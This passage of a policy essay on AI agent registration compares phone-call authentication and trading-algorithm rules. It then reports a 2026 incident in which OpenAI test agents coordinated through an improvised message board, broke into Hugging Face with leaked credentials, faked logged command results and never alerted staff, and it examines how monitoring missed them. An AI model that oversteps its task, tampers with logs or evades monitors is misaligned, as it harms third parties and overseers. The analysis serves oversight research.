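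None of these studies measures how many agents run on open-weight models. Harmful agents may be more likely than others to use these models, because an operator who has lost an account for fraud has more reason to switch to one than a traveller using an agent to find a hotel. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but writing a convincing scam email doesn't require the best model. Upstream rules on the three main suppliers could then have the same weakness as a register, covering most agents but missing many of the dangerous ones. An agent on an open-weight model still needs a computer to run on, and the largest models usually need a server with several specialised chips.

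## What registration achieved for telephone calls and trading algorithms

No register of AI agents has run long enough to show whether it reduces harm, and counting agents can't show that either. The closest comparisons are telephone calls and share orders. Software generates both in huge numbers, both often pass through several companies, and regulators have spent years trying to establish who started them. American phone carriers sign calls and register with the telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). European trading firms attach an identifier to each algorithm's orders, and American brokers must check orders before an exchange receives them.

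### How a carrier signs a call

Caller ID is easy to fake, so robocallers (people who make automated calls) can pose as a bank or a neighbour. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards meant to prevent this. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes how it works. The carrier that puts a call onto the network creates a digital record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade for how well it knows the caller. It signs the record and sends it with the call. The receiving carrier checks the signature with a public key.

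The grades, or attestation levels, run from A to C. The table shows how often calls arrived with each grade, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects its figures from hundreds of carriers that use the software.

| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
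|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer's identity and right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | The customer's identity only | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, often because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A C-level call was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level one, so the grades are informative. But A-level calls are so much more common that, by these figures, they still made up about two in five signed robocalls. The signature, like a delegated credential for an agent, identifies who vouched for the caller but doesn't show that the caller is honest.

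### Calls that lose their signature

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. (The three levels in the table add up to only 47.5%, a difference the company doesn't explain.) Some calls were never signed, and others lost their signature on the way. Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so if one carrier in the middle uses older switching equipment, the carriers after it receive an unsigned call. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups, complained that this wasted the effort their members had put into signing.

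A small loss at each handoff can produce a figure like that. If every call started with a signature and went through four handoffs, losing 14% of the remaining signatures at each one would leave about 55% at the end.

Signing is less common among smaller carriers. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, and attributes the difference to smaller carriers' slower replacement of old networks. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* suggests that some carriers may also be deliberately sending calls they have signed through old equipment to remove their own names, much as the hotel sub-agent drops the traveller's token and logs in with its company's ordinary account. This would be hard to prove, because the old equipment removes the information that would identify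 the carrier.

### A grades for fake numbers

A carrier grades its own customers' calls and earns money from them. In 2024 Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice and a number the caller had no right to use. Lingo had accepted the customer's assurance about its numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare companies, and more than half had an A or a B. In August 2026, the ten carriers whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

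Careful carriers also make mistakes. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for carriers, found that some of the largest carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with 57% for other carriers.

Resale makes grading harder. A carrier may sell capacity to a reseller, which sells it to another, so the company that signs the call may be several steps away from the caller. In May 2026, the FCC proposed that the company that serves the caller directly should choose the grade. For agents, the equivalent would be to make the company that deals with the traveller, rather than the one that contacts the bank, vouch for the traveller.

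The STI Governance Authority, an industry body, controls who may sign calls. It told the FCC that, on its own initiative, it had permanently withdrawn that right only from carriers that hadn't paid their fees or supplied revenue figures. It had also acted after FCC enforcement, and some carriers had corrected how they graded calls after complaints. The FCC still thinks the Authority has been too lenient.

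### The register of carriers

Since 2021 the FCC has also kept the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each carrier files its business details and a plan for preventing illegal robocalls, and carriers may accept calls directly only from companies in the database. This combines a registry with a gate, so removal from the database should cut a company off from American phone networks.

The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts over 11,000 filings and more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. One order in August 2025 removed 1,203 companies because their filings lacked required information. The database had accepted screenshots, tax documents and other irrelevant files that carriers submitted instead of a robocall mitigation plan. Senator Warner's draft would let AI agent providers register by self-attestation, and the phone database shows how many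 worthless entries that can produce.

Removals have continued, with 14 more companies removed on 2 September 2026 (Sandberg, 2026, *FCC CRACKDOWN ON ILLEGAL ROBOCALLERS!*). But the process can be slow. The FCC notified Digital Solutions in April 2026 that its filing was deficient but didn't order other carriers to block the company until October (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*), and an autodialler can place a great many calls in six months.

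Removed companies also come back. One Owl Telecom had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The FCC suspects that some people file entries for dummy companies in advance, so that a removed carrier can resume business under another name. It is considering whether to require a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay up to a set amount if the company doesn't. That would make registering under each new name more expensive and give the government some chance of collecting its fines. The same measure might work against agent operators who register repeatedly, though it would be hard on a student running one agent.

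### Tracing a call backwards

To find the source of a suspicious call, the Industry Traceback Group, an industry consortium that the FCC oversees, starts with the carrier that delivered it. That carrier names the company that handed it the call, which names the one before it, and so on until the trail reaches the caller's own carrier. A surviving signature can shorten the search, but traceback can work across equipment that drops signatures, as long as every carrier keeps records and responds to the group's requests.

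The FCC can penalize carriers that don't answer traceback requests by removing them from the database. In June 2026 it removed SK Teleco, which hadn't responded adequately to 16 requests. The National Consumer Law Center pointed out that other carriers had kept accepting SK Teleco's traffic even though many earlier traces had alerted them to its part in scam calls.

Traceback seems the part of the phone system most worth copying for agents. Each company has to know only which company gave it the task and which company it called next, so traceback doesn't need a complete list of callers or a single identifier carried from start to finish. It would show how agents are linked, which a list of names doesn't, but only after the event and only among companies that someone can compel to answer.

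### Whether robocalls declined

The call-protection company YouMail estimates that Americans received 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. It fell to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, but July's 4.35 billion was the highest monthly total in a year. Of those July calls, 49% were telemarketing or suspected scams, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

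These totals are a crude test, because they include legal calls such as pharmacy reminders, and illegal calls might have grown without the rules. Complaints are more encouraging. The FCC received 906,622 informal robocall complaints from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease, though people may also have stopped bothering to complain. I would expect a very successful system to have had a clearer effect on call volumes, but the figures don't rule out a modest benefit.

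Scammers can also avoid the system without faking a number, because a call from a real number rented from an internet phone company can receive an accurate A-level attestation. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that robocallers had exploited the growing number of such companies with access to phone numbers. In November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from obtaining US numbers directly (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

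### Identifiers for trading algorithms

Share trading has come closer to registering the software itself. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, in force since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the regulator of any exchange where it trades this way as a member. Orders from an exchange's members must also carry codes identifying the algorithm and the person responsible. A firm chooses its own codes, but it must never use the same one for more than one set of program code or trading strategy. The same code applies wherever the algorithm trades, so there is no need to count running copies.

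However, the code identifying an algorithm doesn't stay with an order through every company. Firms send regulators transaction reports with one field for the algorithm or person that made the investment decision and another for the algorithm or person that executed the trade. If a client outside the firm decided how to execute the trade, the broker enters a standard code instead of one identifying the client's algorithm. The report still identifies the client, so a regulator can ask them which software they used. This process is closer to traceback than to an unbroken chain of credentials.

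The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, reviewed the rules on algorithmic trading in 2021 and found no fundamental problems. This is weak evidence for identifiers in particular, because they were introduced alongside requirements for testing, order limits and a way to cancel all of a firm's orders at once. Identifiers don't stop a burst of trading, but they help investigators reconstruct it afterwards.

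In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion by mistake. The European rules still applied, because Britain had kept them after leaving the EU. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. A stricter limit on the size of the order would have prevented these sales, but knowing the algorithm's identity would not have, because it was a legitimate algorithm doing what it had been set to do.

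### Brokers that have to check orders first

Some brokers used to let fast traders send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any check. The research firm Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" accounted for 38% of US share trading in 2009. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with narrow exceptions. The exchange doesn't need to know which algorithm produced an order or how many others contributed to it.

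The SEC's market access rule didn't prevent the accident at Knight Capital in August 2012. Knight had failed to update one of eight servers, and its software sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Everyone knew the orders were Knight's, but knowing this didn't stop them. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks at the last point before its orders left for the exchanges, and fined it $12 million in the first case under the rule.

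A later case more closely resembles a delegation chain. In 2014 the SEC charged Wedbush Securities, a large broker, with giving customers market access without adequate controls. Some customers had thousands of essentially anonymous traders overseas, and many traded through platforms whose settings Wedbush didn't exclusively control. Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million. The SEC didn't have to identify every trader to hold the broker responsible. These cases can't show how many accidents the rule has prevented, because blocked orders rarely make the news.

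### Registering the companies in the middle

Both systems suggest that it is more practical to regulate intermediaries than every automated caller or trader. In April 2026, the database listed 10,872 carriers, or one for about every 43,000 of the roughly 471 million US phone lines. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, traced 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers.

But a short list of intermediaries helps only if they have a reason to turn business away. A broker can face losses when a customer's trades go wrong, and it needs capital and a licence to operate. A phone carrier earns money from a scam call much as it does from any other call. Internet phone companies may hold no FCC licence, so for some of them the database is the main barrier to entry. This difference may partly explain why brokers' checks look stronger, although brokers mostly guard against mistakes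 and reckless customers, while carriers face criminals who adapt.

The comparison fits agents less well because carriers and brokers control access to a phone network or an exchange, while anyone with a computer can run an agent and reach most websites over an ordinary internet connection. Registering every agent operator would be more like registering callers than registering carriers. Payment networks, large platforms and the companies that serve models are closer equivalents to carriers and brokers. Know-your-customer checks on computing apply the same idea further upstream.

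Such checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. The FCC has proposed that phone companies collect a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. Bode (2026) reports that 16 groups objected on privacy grounds in August 2026. Someone hiding from a violent partner might have good reason to withhold those details when buying a phone or using an agent.

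Tracing responsibility would also be harder for agents than for phone calls, even if every intermediary cooperated. Carriers pass on the same call, so the victim hears the recording the caller played. Agents turn one request into different ones, so a trace from a fraudulent hotel booking might lead back through four companies to a traveller who only asked for a cheap hotel near the river.

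## What the July 2026 Hugging Face incident shows

OpenAI took until 20 July 2026 to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the week before, even though it owned the models, ran the agents and kept the logs. Tracing a task through four companies should be much harder.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. The same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concentrated on how the agents behaved and worked together, while OpenAI also described its response.

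### How separate agents joined up

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

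Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

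The group soon had delegation chains of its own. After about ten hours, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. This second agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. Agents accepted assignments from each other, although OpenAI had given the coordinator no authority. Some gave up their chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group.

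The agents also built a small identity system. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A key could show that two messages came from the same sender, but nobody outside the group vouched for any of the senders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

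In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described agents trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they expected the grader to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their flags, so the effort gained them nothing. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

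### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used an earlier message board and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity during an ExploitGym run | Responders found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board | The leaders handling the outage didn't realise the board mattered |
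| 8 July | Agents started a new board, a day after testing resumed | OpenAI did not respond to it until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It didn't know who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI received a new alert, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security team |

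Forlini concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That seems right for July, but events in May and June suggest another failure. People at OpenAI had already seen agents communicating when they shouldn't have been, and either the right colleagues didn't hear about it or they weren't worried enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't yet understand what the board meant for containment. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

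No agent is known to have alerted staff. METR found between three and six that considered telling a person, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything. Agents sometimes asked the board for permission instead. When one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. A simple reporting channel might have helped a little, though METR saw no agent look for one.

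### What the investigators could check

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July, so they couldn't check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or of a later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that, apart from redactions it marks in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also discloses that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

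The evidence for that one week is fairly complete. On their second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR picked 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and probably identified the senders of another six.

Many transcripts were millions of word fragments long, too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. The figure of 700 attackers is therefore an estimate, and the search for agents that alerted staff could have missed one. But if an alert had reached anyone,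 OpenAI would probably have found it in its own investigation.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents faked the recorded results of commands. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent successfully rewrite earlier entries. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though OpenAI may mean that its logs correctly recorded what each command returned, even when an agent had faked the result. Either way, activity logs are less reliable if agents can influence what goes into them, which is a problem for any registration scheme that depends on operators' records.

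### What a registry could have added

The only relevant entry in a public register of operators would have been OpenAI, which was already well known. Hugging Face lacked a link between the intruder and OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing whose agent the intruder was.

An agent identifier on every request could have revealed the link to OpenAI several days earlier. But these agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed online, and they sent some of their traffic through other companies' computers. Agents that took such steps would be unlikely to keep an accurate identifier. OpenAI could have added identifiers that the agents couldn't control to all traffic leaving its network, but it hadn't meant these agents to send any. Hugging Face's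 investigation did find the name of an OpenAI server, which helped the two companies confirm the connection on 20 July.

No list made beforehand could have recorded which agents would work together, because the links formed during the run and 1,200 agents make 719,400 possible pairs. But a list of *permitted* links would have been easy to write, because OpenAI hadn't permitted any. Every message between two of these agents broke the rules, so a monitor didn't have to understand who was delegating what to whom. On the Lisbon trip, agents are supposed to call each other, so a monitor would have to pick out the few calls that were wrong.

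### Control without knowledge

Because OpenAI owned everything involved, it could act quickly once it knew what was happening. It didn't need to identify 1,200 agents or ask another company for help. It began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. But it didn't report until 23 July that the related family of research models had been shut down, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used the main model, so finding every copy of a widely used model could take much longer.

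OpenAI owned the models and ran the test environment throughout the 11 days between the first message on the new board and the alert, but this control achieved little in that time. Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems, which counts in favour of defences at the point of use. Luck may have helped too, because many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

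Controlling an upstream input is therefore useful only if someone also watches how agents use it. The incident was a favourable case for such control because one company had both the logs and the power to stop the agents. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to several operators using different suppliers, each company might have seen only a few odd messages.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI cut back its research systems' internet access, required stronger isolation for risky tests and locked away the research model. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

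The most relevant change for delegation is wider monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal coding work this way and is now extending the monitoring to training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing escalation rules that will cover unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule might have changed the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

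OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is easier to catch behaviour after studying it, and the outside investigation didn't test the claim. This kind of monitoring also depends on agents reasoning openly. These agents did, and METR found that they sought to fake the records of their actions but didn't try to disguise their reasoning. Later models may reason less openly.

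*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety laws. The incident came too late to shape the June draft of the AI AGENT Act. Since none of the three registration schemes covers internal tests, a law to prevent a repeat would have to apply to developers before they release a model.

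### One test with the safeguards reduced

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running agents with the instructions and software of its ordinary products could cut the rate at which they attacked systems outside their task by more than a factor of 100. These are the company's own preliminary results, but they are a good reason not to apply the July figures to ordinary agents, such as those that book flights.

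These figures are hard to generalise from. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. Overall participation may therefore have been low because few agents found the board, not because most would have refused. The 90% rate isn't typical either, because the agents that found the board were mostly stuck on tasks they couldn't solve. METR didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, but it cites reports of other companies' agents also setting up improvised message boards.

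## What experiments show about teams of agents

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, so a rule on that model could have covered them. Such upstream controls would be much weaker if a large team of agents on freely available models could do the same work as a frontier model. Researchers have begun to measure when teams beat single agents and how much extra compute the teams need. Both depend heavily on whether the task splits into separate parts and whether software can check the result.

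### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same instructions and tools and a matched computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work separately and software joins their answers. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns the work and checks it. The agents in a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, setup and task set.

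| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% for independent teams, −19% for centralised ones |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read company filings while others followed the news or studied operations. In the planning game, each step depended on the last, so there was little work to divide. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object in three turns, while a team used up its budget on messages. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

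Extra agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On the software and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 94% of cases. There are exceptions, such as the small gain on office tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the paper, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

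The budgets also seem to have been unequal. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the budgets covered the agents' reasoning but not the messages between them. If so, the comparison favoured teams, which makes their poor average stronger evidence against them.

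*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be everything a single agent has read and worked out, Y the correct answer, and M the message that one agent in a team passes to the next. M comes only from C, so it can't contain more information about Y than C does: I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). An ideal agent with C could therefore always do at least as well as one with only M. But real models overlook things in long or cluttered material, so a team that filters the material may do better.

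One experiment compared single agents with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same allowance of reasoning text. The smallest allowance left too little room for useful reasoning. At every larger allowance, a single agent scored highest or was statistically tied with the best team.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Compared with a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Coordinators were particularly good at catching omissions because they compared the agents' results before combining them.

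Independent teams failed about 63% of the time, 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed about 53% of the time. The 17.2 figure therefore can't mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The independent teams' design also put them at a disadvantage, since it had no step for voting on the answers or picking the best one.

### What extra compute buys

Outside experiments, an operator can give a team a bigger budget. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to search the web in parallel. On the company's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which sub-agents can easily divide among themselves.

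Anthropic reports that agents use about four times as much text as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as much, so a team uses nearly four times as much as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the amount of text used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These figures suggest that a team is largely a way to apply more compute to a question than one agent can use. They don't show that extra text produced 80% of the 90.2% gain, because that gain was measured on a different test.

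*Agensh* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) tested teams of up to 1,024 agents. The agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch without internet access. They all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part in the Hugging Face attack, and chose their own jobs without a coordinator. On five very hard programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a document converter, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

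The last eightfold increase in the number of agents added only about four percentage points. Zhan and colleagues held time constant but not compute, so their results show what an operator with plenty of money could finish in an afternoon, but they don't show that teams are efficient. Kim and colleagues' earlier warning that agents in teams of more than three or four would have too little capacity to reason applies when the whole team shares a fixed budget.

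In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used all 200 programs in the same benchmark. Their teams, which had a lead and four or five workers on average, outperformed single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The gains were largest on the easier programs, which fits poorly with the idea that teams help most where single agents struggle.

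### Small models against a frontier model

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) compared small agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. The 12 tasks ranged from speeding up chip software to writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and most runs lasted 12 hours. Software scored the candidate solutions, so the researchers could keep the best one.

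The researchers first looked for the best way to use 100 small agents. Ten separate teams of ten, each with its own message board, beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where that was tried.

The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts averages μ + σa, where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) and a rises with N, from 1.54 for 10 attempts to 2.51 for 100. On one task, classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100, and the measured result was 81.5. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives 92.1 for the best of ten teams, and the measured result was 95.1.

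A team of 100 has only one attempt, and its members tend to settle on the same approach. The formula is less accurate elsewhere, but for 9 of the 12 tasks it correctly predicted whether small teams would win.

Wang and colleagues had enough runs of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare costs on eight tasks. For the price of five Sol agents, teams of small Qwen agents did better on four of them. On one set of proofs, eight teams scored 52.0 and the five Sol agents scored 47.9, so 80 weak agents could replace five strong ones there. If the researchers priced Qwen by the amount of text instead of by chip time, the small agents matched or beat Sol on six tasks.

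This is good evidence that many weak agents can sometimes match a frontier model without costing more. But the Sol agents worked alone, and teams of them might have done better. Teams of ten also ran each task only 10 or 11 times. Above all, the method depends on automatic scoring. Without it, an operator with eight different answers needs another way to find the best one.

These teams also didn't need a delegation chain. Agents read each other's posts and decided what to do next, so there was no handoff for a delegated credential to record. When the researchers added a manager that assigned all the work, results got worse on the three tasks they reported, because workers had to wait for instructions and could share discoveries only through the manager. Kim and colleagues' agent teams did benefit from a coordinator on financial tasks, so the best structure probably depends on how easily the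 work can be split into separate parts.

### Groups that behave differently from their members

Tests of one agent can be a poor guide to how a group behaves. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents choose between two words and rewarded them for choosing the same one (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). The agents remembered their last five rounds as they moved on to new partners. Some groups strengthened a preference their members already had, and others developed one their members lacked.

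A few groups reversed their members' preference. Agents running on Meta's Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000. The researchers simulated large groups from recorded probabilities instead of running the model each time.

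A word game is very different from an attack on a company. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a departure from the group members' own preferences, not from human values. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes similar shifts in groups of agents that discuss opinions, but they appeared only with certain models and topics.

Capable models can also cooperate poorly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told groups of agents to earn as much as possible together. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while those on the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped, so this looks like a fault that developers can correct.

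People can cause harm by combining models that each seem safe, and Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do. On their one hacking task, the best of 100 separate Qwen agents scored 6 on a 16-point scale, and the best of ten teams scored 7. A rule requiring developers to test models before release would therefore miss some of what teams can do if it covered only single agents.

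### Tasks the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments use tasks with a known answer or an automatic score, and all of them run the agents inside one research team's system. None follows a task such as the Lisbon trip through several companies. Kim and colleagues say their tests also don't cover robots, multi-user work or long projects.

The experiments also leave out fraud, one of the main harms that registries and gates are meant to prevent. A scam succeeds only if a person believes it, which is hard to reproduce in a test with an automatic score. A team's success at writing proofs or chip software is therefore weak evidence of how well it would deceive people.

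### How much depends on the strongest model

Samway and colleagues varied the lead agent while keeping all the workers on Luna, a cheap version of GPT-5.6. Replacing a Luna lead with Terra, the middle version, raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. A Terra lead with Luna workers still scored 10.3% below Sol working alone.

Cheap worker agents helped a strong lead agent with some jobs but not others. A team with a Sol lead and 16 Luna agents that explored the program and helped to plan came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. When Luna agents wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

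Kim and colleagues found that strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong coordinator in web research. The two results are compatible if the strongest model should do the hardest part of the task, which in web research is probably the searching. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than letting Sonnet 3.7 use twice as much text.

The same pattern is clearer in the hacking task. Even ten teams of Qwen agents reached only 7 out of 16, while agents on a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 16 without working in teams. Restricting access to the strongest models could therefore limit what teams can do on many tasks. It would have less effect where software can score many attempts that each take little compute.

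### The trace a large team leaves

Adding agents increases total compute even when each agent works efficiently. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications each used the least text in groups of about eight, but the total kept rising as the group grew. If a team uses a closed model, that activity passes through the supplier's computers. The supplier should easily notice a thousand agents working for six hours on one account, though an operator could divide them among several accounts or suppliers.

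A team of agents running on an open-weight model leaves evidence wherever its chips are. Wang and colleagues served ten to twelve Qwen agents on every four Nvidia H200 chips, so a team of 100 needed up to 40 chips for 12 hours. At that ratio, 1,024 agents would need roughly 340 to 410 chips, which is a substantial rental but far fewer than frontier training uses. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations in 12 hours, or about 1/5,800 of the EU's threshold for training compute.

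The arrangement that worked best, ten teams of ten, is also easier to hide because the teams don't have to run at the same time. An operator could run them one after another on four chips for five days, which would cost about $2,200 at the price the researchers used.

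## Chips as a point of control and the record of enforcement

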